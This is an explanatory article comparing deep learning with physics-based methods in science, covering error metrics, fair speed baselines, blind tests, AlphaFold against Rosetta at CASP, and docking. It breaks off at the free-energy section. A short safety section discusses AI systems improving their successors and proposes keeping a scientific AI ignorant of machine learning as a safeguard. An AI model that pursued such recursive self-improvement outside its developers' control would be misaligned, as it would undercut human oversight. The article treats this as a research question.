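# Performance Gaps Between Deep Learning and Physics-Based Methods in Science

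## What a performance gap measures and why it matters

A performance gap is the difference in accuracy, speed or both between a deep learning method and a physics-based method on the same task. Deep learning is a branch of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks, which learn the rule from input to output from examples instead of having a programmer write it. These networks now compete with physics-based methods, which compute their answers from physical equations or a hand-built energy function. The size of the gap depends a good deal on how researchers set up the comparison.

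### Two ways to predict a physical system

Suppose a cup of coffee at 90 °C stands in a room at 20 °C, and we want to predict its temperature after 20 minutes. Under Newton's law of cooling, the coffee cools at a rate proportional to the difference between its temperature and the room's. If the rate is 3% of the difference per minute, the exact solution is 58.4 °C. A computer can approximate this by reducing the difference by 3% for each one-minute step, which gives 58.1 °C after 20 steps. The small error comes from the length of the step. Using two ten-minute steps takes a tenth of the arithmetic but gives 54.3 °C, about 4 degrees too low. Most simulation methods have a similar setting, such as a time step, grid spacing or number of iterations, that trades computing time for accuracy.

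The other route is to fit a network to measurements, without using a law of cooling. Someone records the temperatures of several thousand cups, along with each cup's size, its starting temperature, the room temperature and the time elapsed. Fitting, or training, adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs come close to the measured temperatures. The trained network can then predict the temperature after 2 minutes or 200 in a single pass. It may also learn effects that the simple law leaves out, such as evaporation. But if every cup in the records was china, the network may not give a sensible answer for a steel flask, whereas the equation needs only a new constant.

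The advantage a network can have over a physics-based method depends on where its training examples come from. A network trained on measurements can in principle become more accurate than any equation scientists have the computing power to solve. In fluid dynamics and quantum chemistry, the examples usually come from a physics-based solver. The network then inherits the solver's errors, so its advantage has to be mainly speed.

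### The accuracy gap

The accuracy gap is the difference in error or score between two methods on the same test. A common measure of error is the root mean square error (RMSE). For n predictions x and the corresponding observations y,

RMSE = √( [(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²] / n ).

The following invented forecasts give the noon temperature on four days, in °C.

| Day | Observed | Physics-based forecast | Learned forecast |
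|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 | 17 |
| 4 | 11 | 17 | 9 |

The physics-based forecast has errors of 0, 0, 0 and 6 °C. The squared errors sum to 36 and average 9, so the RMSE is 3 °C. The learned forecast is off by 2 °C every day, so its RMSE is 2 °C. Percentage improvement is the reduction in error divided by the error of the baseline, which is the existing method used for comparison. Here it is (3 − 2) / 3, or 33%. Skipping the square root and comparing the mean squared errors, 9 and 4, gives an improvement of 56% for the same forecasts.

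A different metric can reverse the ranking. The mean absolute error, which averages the sizes of the misses without squaring them, is 1.5 °C for the physics-based forecast and 2 °C for the learned one. The learned forecast has the lower RMSE because squaring gives more weight to the physics-based forecast's one large miss, on day 4.

A forecast can achieve a lower RMSE by never predicting extremes such as storms and heatwaves. Suppose tomorrow's wind will be either 10 or 30 metres per second, with equal chances. A forecast of 20 is always wrong by 10, for an RMSE of 10. A forecaster who picks either 10 or 30 is right half the time and wrong by 20 the other half, for an RMSE of about 14. The forecast of 20 scores better although it never predicts the storm. Many learned weather models are trained to minimise squared error, which gives them an advantage when they are evaluated by RMSE. Biegert,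 Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared three learned models with a leading physics-based model on identical forecasts and observations from 2022. The physics-based model generally came first when they scored only the record-breaking events that had occurred. It came last at longer lead times under a score that also penalised false alarms.

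The gap also depends on the choice of baseline. For example, if a network has an RMSE of 2.0 °C, its RMSE is 50% lower than that of an old physics code at 4.0 °C, but only 9% lower than that of the best current code at 2.2 °C.

The choice of test set also changes the measured gap, even when the methods stay the same. Suppose a physics-based method has an RMSE of 3 °C on every kind of case, while a network has an RMSE of 1 °C on cases that resemble its training data and 6 °C on cases that do not. If every test case is familiar, the network's error is 67% lower than the physics-based method's. If one case in five is unfamiliar, the network's overall RMSE rises to 2.8 °C and its lead shrinks to 6%. If half the cases are unfamiliar, its RMSE reaches 4.3 °C, which is 43% higher than the physics-based method's. Published comparisons show a similar effect, even between two networks. In *Classical,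 Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for the Fourier neural operator and the U-Net. The Fourier neural operator outperformed the U-Net on every task in one benchmark collection, on 43% of the tasks in a second and on 20% in a third.

### The speed gap and the fair baseline

The speed gap is the ratio of the computing times two methods need to reach the same accuracy. If the accuracies differ, the ratio means little, because a method can gain speed just by giving up accuracy. The coffee calculation, for example, would be ten times faster with two steps than with twenty. Real solvers can often take longer steps and lose little accuracy. In *Acceleration of horizontal numerical advection for atmospheric modeling through surrogate modeling* (2026), a study of how wind carries material through the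 air, the conventional solver ran 12 times faster with time steps four times as long, and lost little accuracy. The learned solvers had about the same speed and accuracy at that setting. They reached a further 92-fold speedup only with still longer steps, where their agreement with the reference fell to an r² of 0.599 (1 would be perfect).

Differences in hardware also inflate speed ratios. Neural networks run well on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel, while many older physics codes run only on ordinary processors. *Hybrid Neural World Models* (2026) compares a solver that simulates an oscillating chemical reaction with a network that imitates the simulation. The network was 72 times faster when both ran on the same ordinary processor, and 734 times faster when the network ran on a GPU and the solver remained on the ordinary processor.

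Differences in accuracy and hardware have multiplying effects on a speed comparison. Suppose a network predicts a two-dimensional flow in 1 second on a GPU with 5% error, while the solver that produced its training data takes 1,000 seconds on one processor core with 0.1% error. Making the solver's grid 2.7 times coarser in each direction leaves about 7 times fewer cells and allows time steps 2.7 times as long, which cuts its work about 20-fold. If the solver's error then rises to 5%, and it runs five times faster on the GPU, it would take about 10 seconds at the same accuracy and on the same hardware as the network.

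| Comparison | Solver | Network | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine grid on one core, network on GPU | 1,000 s | 1 s | 1,000× |
| Coarser grid, equal accuracy | 50 s | 1 s | 50× |
| Coarser grid, equal accuracy, both on the GPU | 10 s | 1 s | 10× |

A fair baseline removes these distortions. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) found weak baselines behind most speed claims for learned fluid solvers and set out two rules for fair comparison. Researchers should compare methods at equal accuracy or equal runtime, and they should use a physics-based method that is efficient for the problem. McGreivy and Hakim also ask researchers to justify their choice of hardware, but accept that no single rule fits every case because some methods gain little from a GPU. They warn against comparing a network specialised for one equation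 with a general-purpose package, which gives up speed to handle many equations.

The invented case has a close counterpart in engineering. Topology optimization means placing a limited amount of material to give a structure a desired property, such as the greatest possible stiffness. In *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization*, Yang and Wang (2026) re-ran a network called Optimize Any Topology, whose published timings implied a 134-fold speedup over a conventional algorithm on a 256 × 256 grid. When they ran the original code for both methods on one workstation, the speedup was 78.6-fold. An efficient GPU version of the same conventional algorithm took 8.76 seconds against the network's 0.47, which reduced the speedup to 18.6-fold. When Yang and Wang timed the conventional code only until its design was as good as the network's, the speedup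 fell to 3.47-fold.

That last figure is the least reliable of the four. It comes from five test problems, and in two of them the conventional code never matched the network. Yang and Wang also located the matching point after the runs, which favors the conventional code. Not every learned method loses its lead in such comparisons. A second network was slower than the efficient conventional code on all six problems they tried, but another design generator remained more than 10,000 times faster than the conventional code from its own article. Yang and Wang did not test whether a better conventional algorithm would close that gap.

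Even a fair ratio covers only the cost of one prediction. Someone must first produce the training data and train the network. McGreivy and Hakim therefore recommend reporting the number of predictions N after which the network has repaid that outlay:

N = (C_data + C_train) / (t_B − t_B/s),

where C_data and C_train are the times for producing data and for training, t_B is the baseline's time for one prediction at the network's accuracy, and s is the speedup. In the invented flow case, 1,000 training simulations at 1,000 seconds each take a million seconds, and training might add 80,000. Each prediction saves 9 seconds, so the network pays off after 120,000 predictions. Huang and colleagues measured this break-even point for flow through a porous material, and no network with an error below 1% reached it before about 31,000 predictions. They also recalculated a published application in which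 the network was 440 times faster per prediction, and found it about 1.5 times faster once they counted data and training. A weather service that issues forecasts every day for years can recover such costs. An engineer with fifty designs to check probably cannot.

A network may also replace only one part of a larger simulation. If that part takes 10% of the runtime, even reducing its runtime to zero makes the whole simulation only 1.11 times faster. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) reports a negative result for such a case, based on a comparison of the full run, at equal fidelity, with the solver that scientists actually use.

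### Blind tests and retrospective tests

In a retrospective test, researchers run their method on cases whose answers already exist. In a blind test, they submit predictions before anyone outside the experiment can know the answer.

Retrospective tests can mislead even when researchers are honest. The training data may contain the answers or near copies of them. Researchers may also try many versions of a method and report the best. If 20 versions of a network all have a true error of 3.0 °C, and the test is small enough that chance shifts each measured error by about 0.2 °C, the best of the 20 will typically show an error near 2.6 °C. That 12% improvement will vanish on new data. Careful researchers keep the answers out of the training data by testing on a later period, as Biegert and colleagues did with the year 2022, but anyone can still adjust a method to fit those answers because they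 are already known.

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a well-known blind test, has evaluated predictions of protein structure every two years since 1994. Laboratories about to determine a structure tell the organisers, who release the protein's sequence while the structure is still secret. Research groups submit their predicted shapes, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental result. Under the rules of the 2026 round, assessors may not compete in the part they judge (CASP, 2026).

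Even in CASP, the answers can become public before the deadline. In the 2024 round, participants had to predict how 25 small molecules bind to an enzyme of the virus that causes COVID-19. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* (Gilson, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2025) reports that five of the 25 structures had been public well before the deadline. The assessors learned this months later, dropped the five and recalculated the results.

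Weather forecasting allows blind tests because nobody knows the outcome in advance. Since August 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run a public contest for forecasts three and four weeks ahead, which drew more than 45 teams in its first year (ECMWF, 2026). In *The AI Weather Quest*, Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2026) analysed the first six months. Very few learned models were significantly better than the leading physics-based models, and those few used physics-based forecasts as an input. The winner, MicroDuet, uses a neural network to correct the output of ECMWF's own physics model. The best system without physics-based input showed a clear advantage mainly for rain and snow. Forecasts at this range are hard for every method, so the results do not carry over to forecasts for next week, but they do show that the "learned" and "physics-based" categories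 can overlap.

*A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026) recommends blind tests as a complement to standing benchmarks because the two address different questions. It adds that blind tests often expose areas where current benchmarks fail to predict performance. A speed comparison has no answer to hide, so the nearest equivalent to a blind test is a re-run by outsiders, such as Yang and Wang's.

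### Safety and the cases with published evidence

The size of these gaps matters for AI safety as well as for science. An AI system that understands machine learning could help design its successors, each better at designing the next. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes weak forms of this loop, with humans still taking part, as arguably under way already, and the dynamics as poorly understood. One conceivable safeguard is an ML-ignorant system, an AI for scientific work that its developers deliberately keep from knowing how machine learning works, so that it cannot improve itself by that route. Such a system could not build neural networks for its research either, so it would have to use physics-based and other conventional methods. The gaps between those methods and deep learning indicate how much scientific performance would be lost.

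Published tests can be used to estimate the performance gap in several sciences. For protein structure and drug binding, the main question is accuracy, and CASP provides blind test results for both. Weather forecasting has the most extensive tests, which compare accuracy and computation and cover ten-day forecasts, ensembles of many forecasts, hurricanes and record-breaking extremes. In atomistic simulation and in fluid and climate simulation, networks mostly approximate physics-based solvers, and the claims are mainly about speed.

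## Protein structure prediction: AlphaFold and Rosetta at CASP

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional structure, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read its amino acid sequence cheaply from a gene, but finding the structure by experiment is slow, expensive and sometimes impossible. Researchers have therefore tried for half a century to compute the structure from the sequence.

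Rosetta, which David Baker's group introduced in 1997, represents the physics-based approach. It assembles a structure from small pieces and scores it with an energy function. AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, represents the deep learning approach and outputs the structure directly. AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 round of CASP by a larger margin than in any previous round, and the Baker group came second. That margin understates the gap between deep learning and physics because the Baker group was also using neural networks by 2020.

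### CASP and its scores

CASP participants usually have three weeks to predict a structure, while automatic servers have 72 hours. The assessors see group numbers instead of names. The 2020 round, CASP14, drew 97 research groups with 215 methods, according to the official overview by Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*. The organisers divide large proteins into domains, compact parts that can fold on their own, and score most domains separately. They also sort targets by difficulty. Easy targets have a close relative of known structure that can serve as a template, while the hardest, called free-modelling targets, have no detectable relative of known structure.

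The main score is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the predicted structure over the experimental one as closely as it can, then measures how far each amino acid's central carbon atom lies from its correct position. The distances are in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre. Neighbouring central carbons in a chain are about 3.8 Å apart. The score is

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4,

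where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 Å of their correct positions, P₂ the percentage within 2 Å, and so on. If 60% of a protein's amino acids are within 1 Å, 80% within 2 Å, 90% within 4 Å and 98% within 8 Å, its GDT_TS is (60 + 80 + 90 + 98) / 4 = 82.

Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, give a rough guide to the scale. A score around 20 is close to random. At around 50 the overall fold is right, above 80 most details are also right, and above 95 the prediction is as accurate as a model built from experimental data. Kryshtafovych and colleagues set the practical limit lower, at about 90, because experimental structures also contain errors.

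CASP prefers GDT_TS to the root mean square error because a single misplaced loose end of the protein chain can greatly increase the error. The table compares two invented predictions for a protein of 100 amino acids. The first is nearly perfect except for a misplaced tail, and the second is wrong everywhere.

| Prediction | Root mean square error | GDT_TS | TM-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 amino acids off by 0.8 Å, 10 off by 20 Å | 6.4 Å | 90 | 0.86 |
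| All 100 amino acids off by 6.4 Å | 6.4 Å | 25 | 0.25 |

The TM-score in the last column is a common alternative that replaces the four cutoffs with a smooth curve:

TM-score = (1/L) × Σ 1 / [1 + (dᵢ/d₀)²], with d₀ = 1.24 × ∛(L − 15) − 1.8.

Here L is the number of amino acids and dᵢ is the distance of the i-th one from its correct position. The scale d₀ grows with L so scores for short and long proteins are comparable. A TM-score above about 0.5 usually means the fold is right.

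### How Rosetta builds a structure

Physical approaches rely on a protein's tendency to settle into the shape with the lowest free energy. In principle, a computer could simulate the atoms moving under Newton's laws until they reach that shape, but the calculation is enormous. Huang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Protein Structure Prediction*, mention a simulation of a protein with only 36 amino acids that took 256 supercomputer processors two months. Even with purpose-built hardware, such simulations have folded only proteins of about 10 to 80 amino acids, according to Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021), in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. Many proteins have several hundred. Trying shapes at random is also hopeless, because working through all the shapes of a 100-amino-acid chain would take about 10⁵² years.

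Rosetta shortens the search by reusing pieces of known proteins. For each window of three or nine amino acids in the target sequence, it searches the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures, for fragments likely to have a similar shape. If a stretch of sequence usually forms a helix in known proteins, most of its candidate fragments will be helical.

The assembly starts from a stretched-out chain. Rosetta picks a window at random, gives it the shape of one of the candidate fragments and recalculates the energy of the whole chain. It keeps any change that lowers the energy. A change that raises the energy by ΔE survives with probability

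p = exp(−ΔE / T),

where T is an adjustable setting called the temperature. With T = 1, Rosetta keeps a change that raises the energy by 1 unit 37% of the time, and one that raises it by 3 units 5% of the time. Accepting some bad moves helps the search escape from shapes that are better than their near neighbours but far from the best. Methods that rely on random moves in this way go by the name of Monte Carlo. Different runs end in different places, so researchers launch many of them and choose among the structures with the lowest energies.

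Rosetta's energy function is a sum of terms that, for example, penalise overlapping atoms or reward hydrogen bonds. Huang and colleagues count more than 140 terms in the full-atom version and note that most are knowledge-based, meaning that developers derived them from statistics on known structures. Rosetta is therefore physics-based only in the broad sense that people built its energy function by hand. Like AlphaFold 2, it depends heavily on the Protein Data Bank. Comparing the two is therefore more a test of hand-built rules against learned ones than of equations against data.

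Lupas and colleagues recount that such methods had some impressive successes with small proteins but did not scale to large ones. Overall progress at CASP largely stopped between the fifth round, in 2002, and the twelfth, in 2016.

### Contacts from evolution

Progress resumed when researchers learned to extract structural clues from families of related proteins. Two amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution. If a mutation makes one bulkier, the protein may remain stable only if the other becomes smaller. Researchers can align thousands of related sequences and look for pairs of positions that vary together. Such pairs probably touch, even if they are far apart along the chain.

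Simple correlations produce many false contacts. If position A touches B and B touches C, then A and C will also vary together, although they may never meet. From about 2010, a technique called direct coupling analysis reduced this problem by considering all pairs at once. It fits a probability to every possible sequence a₁, …, a_L of the protein family:

P(a₁, …, a_L) ∝ exp[ Σ hᵢ(aᵢ) + Σ Jᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) ].

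The h terms describe which amino acids each position favours, and the J terms describe the direct link between two positions. The first sum runs over positions and the second over pairs. In the example, the links through B can account for the correlation between A and C, so the model can fit the data without a strong J term between A and C. The pairs with the strongest J terms become the predicted contacts. A program such as Rosetta can then add an energy penalty whenever two of these positions are too far apart, which rules out most wrong folds.

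Direct coupling analysis comes from statistical physics and doesn't use a neural network. In 2017, researchers showed that deep networks could predict contacts more accurately, even for proteins with few known relatives, and could also estimate distances. The leading groups at CASP13 in 2018 adopted such networks, and the best scores on hard targets rose from around 40 to over 60. The first version of AlphaFold won that round, using a network to predict the distances between amino acids and a separate optimisation step to fold the chain to fit them.

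### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 also begins by collecting related sequences from databases and aligning them in a table with one row per sequence and one column per position in the protein. Earlier programs reduced this table to summary statistics before passing them to a neural network. AlphaFold 2 takes the raw alignment as input and builds a second table with an entry for every pair of positions, which comes to describe how those positions relate in space.

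The main part of the network updates both tables many times through attention, a mechanism that computer scientists first developed for translating text. At each layer, every element i of the input produces three lists of numbers: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The network compares the query of one element with the keys of all the others to decide how much information to take from each:

wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d), new value of i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ,

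where d is the length of the query and key lists. If the scaled matches with three elements are 2, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the first element dominates the update. Training determines which elements match. Attention suits proteins because the amino acids that matter most to each other may sit at opposite ends of the chain.

A second part of the network, the structure module, turns the table of pairs into three-dimensional coordinates, refines them and places the side chains, the parts that differ between amino acids. It is designed so that rotating the whole protein does not change the predicted shape. AlphaFold 2 then feeds its results back through the network to improve them further. It also estimates how accurate each part of the predicted structure is.

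DeepMind trained all these parts together on experimental structures from the Protein Data Bank, which held about 175,000 entries in 2021. An error in the final coordinates could therefore lead to adjustments anywhere in the network, including the layers that read the alignment. This was not possible in the 2018 version, whose network learned only to predict distances. Bouatta and colleagues point out that the training data also shape what AlphaFold 2 predicts. Most entries in the archive come from crystals, so AlphaFold 2 is best understood as predicting the shape a protein takes under conditions in which it would crystallise.

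### The CASP14 result

AlphaFold 2 achieved a median GDT_TS of 92.4 across all targets and 87 on free-modelling targets. Half of its predicted structures had a typical error of 1.6 Å or less. By Kryshtafovych and colleagues' measure, about two thirds of the targets had a prediction competitive with experiment. Another group achieved a higher GDT_TS than AlphaFold 2 on only four targets.

CASP ranks groups by z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations better or worse a prediction is than the average prediction for the same target. CASP's official results table, *TS Analysis*, adds these up over 92 domains. AlphaFold 2 came first with 244.0. BAKER, the entry from Baker's group, came second with 90.8, and another entry from the same laboratory came third with 89.0. Per domain, AlphaFold 2 was on average 2.65 standard deviations better than the average prediction, and BAKER was 0.99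 better. Because z-scores measure performance relative to other predictions, AlphaFold 2 was not necessarily 2.7 times as accurate as BAKER, even though its total was 2.7 times as high.

GDT_TS shows the difference more directly. Kinch, Pei and colleagues (2021), in *Topology Evaluation of Models for Difficult Targets in the 14th Round*, assessed the 38 hardest domains. AlphaFold 2 averaged 84.6, while the best entries from any other group on each domain averaged 66.5. No single competitor did that well. One of the largest gaps was on a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, where AlphaFold 2 scored 87.0 and the runner-up 42.9. But on about 40% of the hard domains, some other group came within 15% of AlphaFold 2's score.

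AlphaFold 2's predictions were so good that one CASP assessor wondered aloud whether the group had cheated. Lupas and colleagues, who were also assessors, could test this with a receptor protein from a microbe. They had held X-ray data on the protein for almost a decade but had failed to work out its structure, so there was no answer to leak. AlphaFold 2's prediction, with a GDT_TS of around 80, was accurate enough to let them solve the structure. The next best predictions scored around 55 and had too many local errors to help.

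AlphaFold 2 scored below 70 on five targets. Three were parts of larger complexes, where neighbouring molecules affect the shape, and participants had not received details of the complexes. The reference structures for the other two came from nuclear magnetic resonance, which is often less precise than crystallography. For one of these, the best predictions fitted the raw measurements better than the experimental structure did. Some of the remaining error therefore came from missing information and from the reference structures.

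CASP14 also tested whether physics could add the final details to a predicted structure. Since 2008 the contest has had a refinement category, in which groups start from a fairly good model and try to improve it, often by simulating the atoms. The organisers created it because they believed that methods based on known structures would never reach atomic accuracy without physics. In 2020 only four refinement methods improved their starting models on average, and none came close to the accuracy AlphaFold 2 had reached directly. Kryshtafovych and colleagues (2021) concluded that the organisers' assumption was probably wrong.

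### A cleaner classical baseline

CASP14 was a fair contest, with blind tests on identical targets, but it was a poor test of deep learning against physics because the leading competitors had already adopted neural networks. The clearest example is the Baker group, whose program trRosetta, published in 2020, uses a deep network to predict the distances between amino acids and their relative orientations. It converts these predictions into an energy function and searches for the structure with the lowest energy. Huang and colleagues report that this learned function performed better than hand-built ones despite having only a few terms. The group's CASP14 entries built on trRosetta, using Rosetta to construct and refine structures from the network's predictions. The 18-point difference on hard domains is therefore mostly a gap between two generations of deep learning.

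Results from before deep learning became widespread give a better idea of what classical methods could do. Bouatta and colleagues put the best median GDT_TS on free-modelling targets at about 40 at CASP12 in 2016. The first AlphaFold reached 58.9 in 2018.

| Baseline on hard targets | Baseline GDT_TS | AlphaFold 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of all other groups, CASP14 (mean) | 66.5 | 84.6 | 18 |
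| First AlphaFold, CASP13 (median) | 58.9 | 87 | 28 |
| Best group, CASP12 (median) | about 40 | 87 | about 47 |

Measured against 2016, the gap is about 2.6 times as large as it is within CASP14. It also differs in kind, because a prediction that scores 40 often has even the general fold wrong, while one that scores 87 has most details right. The comparison is rough because each round used different proteins. Protein sequence databases also grew between 2016 and 2020, which would have helped a classical method that used evolutionary contacts. But some groups were already using deep learning in CASP12, so a purely classical method would probably have scored below 40.

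CASP14 included a few entries closer to pure physics, which allows a comparison on the same proteins. UNRES is a simplified physical model that treats each amino acid as a few interacting units instead of simulating every atom. Its developers entered it in three forms: by itself, with predicted contacts, and with templates from related proteins. The Baker group also ran an automatic server, BAKER-ROBETTA, which Kinch and colleagues used as a baseline because it had not changed since CASP13. It therefore predates trRosetta, but it may have used some machine learning. The following averages come from CASP's results table.

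| CASP14 entry | Average z-score | Distance behind AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 2.65 | – |
| BAKER | 0.99 | 1.67 |
| BAKER-ROSETTASERVER | 0.50 | 2.15 |
| UNRES with templates | 0.44 | 2.22 |
| BAKER-ROBETTA | −0.47 | 3.12 |
| UNRES with contacts | −0.75 | 3.40 |
| UNRES by itself | −1.26 | 3.92 |

UNRES by itself was 3.92 standard deviations behind AlphaFold 2, 2.4 times BAKER's gap. The real distance may be larger, since CASP counts any z-score below −2 as −2. The two baselines have different weaknesses, but both show that the gap more than doubles when the competitor does not rely on deep learning.

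The three UNRES entries also show how much a physical method's success can depend on outside information. Predicted contacts raised the average score by about half a standard deviation, and templates raised it by 1.7, enough to put UNRES well above the average entry. Contact predictors in 2020 generally used neural networks, so even the entry that used predicted contacts probably benefited from deep learning. These results come from one physical model, and a different one might have done better.

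The benchmark *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., December 2026) tested whether general-purpose AI coding agents could predict structures from the 2024 round of CASP without a separate neural network. The agents could write their own programs and, in one version of the test, search databases of sequences and structures. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, reached a mean GDT_TS of 56.9 with the databases and 24.1 without them. The agents approached the accuracy of AlphaFold 3, the 2024 successor to AlphaFold 2, when a close template was available, but scored less than half as much when no template existed.

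Zheng and colleagues also tested whether Rosetta's energy function and a traditional force field could pick the better of two attempts by the same agent. Both did barely better than guessing. Two attempts by one agent may be similar in quality, which makes the choice harder, but an energy function must make such choices constantly to guide a search.

These scores probably overstate what conventional methods can achieve, because the agent is a neural network and may already know a lot about proteins. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, gave language models the beginnings of little-studied bacterial proteins and asked them for the next amino acid. Fable 5.2 outperformed every openly available protein language model tested, but not on shuffled sequences. Ouyang (2026), in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, also attributes the folding ability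 of general models to memory. But an ML-ignorant system would also be a neural network, and its developers could teach it about proteins. The benchmark may therefore be a better guide to such a system than to Rosetta or UNRES.

### From CASP15 to CASP17

After 2020, most of the field switched to AlphaFold 2. *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (Simpkin, Mesdaghi and colleagues, 2023) found that most of the best groups at CASP15 in 2022 used DeepMind's software in some way. The best method that was completely independent of it came 28th. This was again an entry from BAKER, the laboratory that created Rosetta, which had by then moved to networks that predict structures directly and used one called RoseTTAFold2. A standard run of AlphaFold 2 did somewhat worse than the leading entries, whose teams often did better by collecting more related sequences.

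In *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report that participants in CASP16, held in 2024, missed none of the single-domain folds, and they describe progress since CASP15 as very subtle. They explain that many of the single-chain targets were harder than they looked because the organisers had taken them from complexes, so a good prediction required modelling the rest of the complex too.

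Scores have levelled off mainly because they are close to the limit that experimental error allows, according to the CASP16 overview by Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026), *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*. The remaining difficulty was mainly with large proteins. The best GDT_TS was below 90 on 21 of the 54 scored units, and only three of those 21 came from proteins with fewer than 500 amino acids. The best single method, Yang-Server, was slightly ahead of AlphaFold 3, largely because it produced fewer poor predictions. AlphaFold 3 improved modestly on AlphaFold 2. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (2025) found that AlphaFold 3's small advantage over AlphaFold 2 on protein complexes disappeared when researchers had AlphaFold 2 generate a very large number of candidates.

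The CASP17 conference opened in Rome on November 30, 2026. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, reported for the Xinhua news agency that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the best of their structures. The report gives rankings but no accuracy scores, so it cannot show whether predictions have become more accurate since 2024. Its information comes from the supercomputer center, which was part of the winning team.

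CASP17 scores will be hard to compare with earlier ones, because lower scores in 2026 could simply reflect harder targets. In its call for targets, CASP asked laboratories for structures that AlphaFold 3 predicts poorly and discouraged those it predicts well. Its requests included very large proteins and proteins with few known relatives.

### Where deep learning has little or no lead

RNA is the clearest case without this gap. Like proteins, RNA molecules are chains that can fold into complicated shapes. CASP16 included 42 RNA targets, and the best deep learning methods were no better than traditional ones. Both usually failed when there was no related structure to copy. The predictions reproduced most of the standard base pairs, which form RNA's double helices, but did very poorly on other pairings. The best group, Vfold, combined a traditional physical method with deep learning.

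Kryshtafovych and colleagues (2026) think RNA structures are hard to predict mainly because training data are scarce, although RNA may also be inherently harder to predict. Laboratories added only 116 RNA-only structures to the Protein Data Bank in 2024. This explanation fits the history of protein prediction, where AlphaFold 2 could draw on decades of experimental work. CASP made RNA a priority for 2026 because new networks were appearing quickly. The 2026 season included 35 RNA targets, by CASP's count, compared with 31 protein targets in the initial release.

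Protein complexes are an intermediate case. Deep learning greatly improved predictions in CASP15, but *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* (2025) classes more than 30% of the 2024 targets as highly challenging, and each group predicted only about a quarter of those correctly. Predictions were worst for antibodies bound to the molecules they recognise. An antibody and its target do not evolve together as the parts of a stable complex do, so their sequences contain few clues about where they touch. The most successful group on these targets generated possible arrangements with a physics-based docking program, then refined them with versions of AlphaFold. Even so, predictions were poor for three of the eight targets. The paper could not determine how much of the success came from the physics. For small drug-like molecules, by contrast, AlphaFold 3 clearly outperformed a traditional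 docking program.

Most of these scores also assume that a protein has one correct structure, but many proteins switch between several shapes as they work. CASP16 included ten targets with multiple known conformations. Some groups modeled both reference states reasonably accurately for five of them, according to *Modeling Alternative Conformational States in CASP16* (2025). Only one of those five yielded a high-accuracy structure for a previously unknown conformation, and related structures were already available for that target. In a separate test, participants predicted the range of relative positions that a short flexible link allows two parts of a protein to take. None of the 35 submissions came close to matching both sets of experimental measurements.

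Current methods' predictions also change too little when the sequence changes slightly. In slides for the CASP16 conference, the assessors listed mutations and shortened chains as known weaknesses. A single mutation can stop a protein from folding, yet a network that relies on related sequences may predict almost the same structure with or without the mutation.

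## Drug binding: learned models against docking and free energy calculation

Most drugs are small molecules that work by binding to a protein, usually in a pocket on its surface. For each candidate molecule, or ligand, drug designers want to predict its pose (position and shape inside the pocket) and its affinity (how tightly it binds). The standard physics-based method for poses is docking, which takes seconds or minutes per molecule. The most accurate physics-based method for affinity is free energy perturbation (FEP), which takes hours of simulation.

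Deep learning overtook docking at predicting how small molecules bind to proteins (their poses) in 2024 with AlphaFold 3, though much of its lead depends on how closely the test cases resemble the training data. The 2025 model Boltz-2 came close to free energy perturbation (FEP) at predicting binding affinity with about a thousandth of the compute, but its accuracy varies widely between proteins.

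### How docking works

A docking program combines a search method, which tries out poses, with a scoring function, which rates them. AutoDock Vina, a widely used free program, starts from a three-dimensional structure of the protein and normally keeps it rigid. The user marks a box around the pocket. Vina places the ligand in the box at random, then repeatedly shifts it, rotates it or twists one of its flexible bonds. After each change it moves the ligand to the nearest low-scoring pose and decides whether to keep the result, using the same kind of rule as Rosetta. The score is

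score = E / (1 + 0.0585 × N),

where E adds up contributions from pairs of nearby atoms and N is the number of bonds that can rotate. Hydrogen bonds and close-fitting contacts lower E, while overlapping atoms raise it. The division penalises flexible ligands, which lose more freedom of movement when they bind. With E = −12 and six rotatable bonds, the score is −8.9 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol).

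Vina's developers fitted the weights of these contributions to data on known complexes, so docking is only partly physics-based. It is fast because it ignores most of the protein's motion and the individual water molecules. These simplifications often leave the pose about right but make the score a poor guide to affinity.

### How free energy perturbation works

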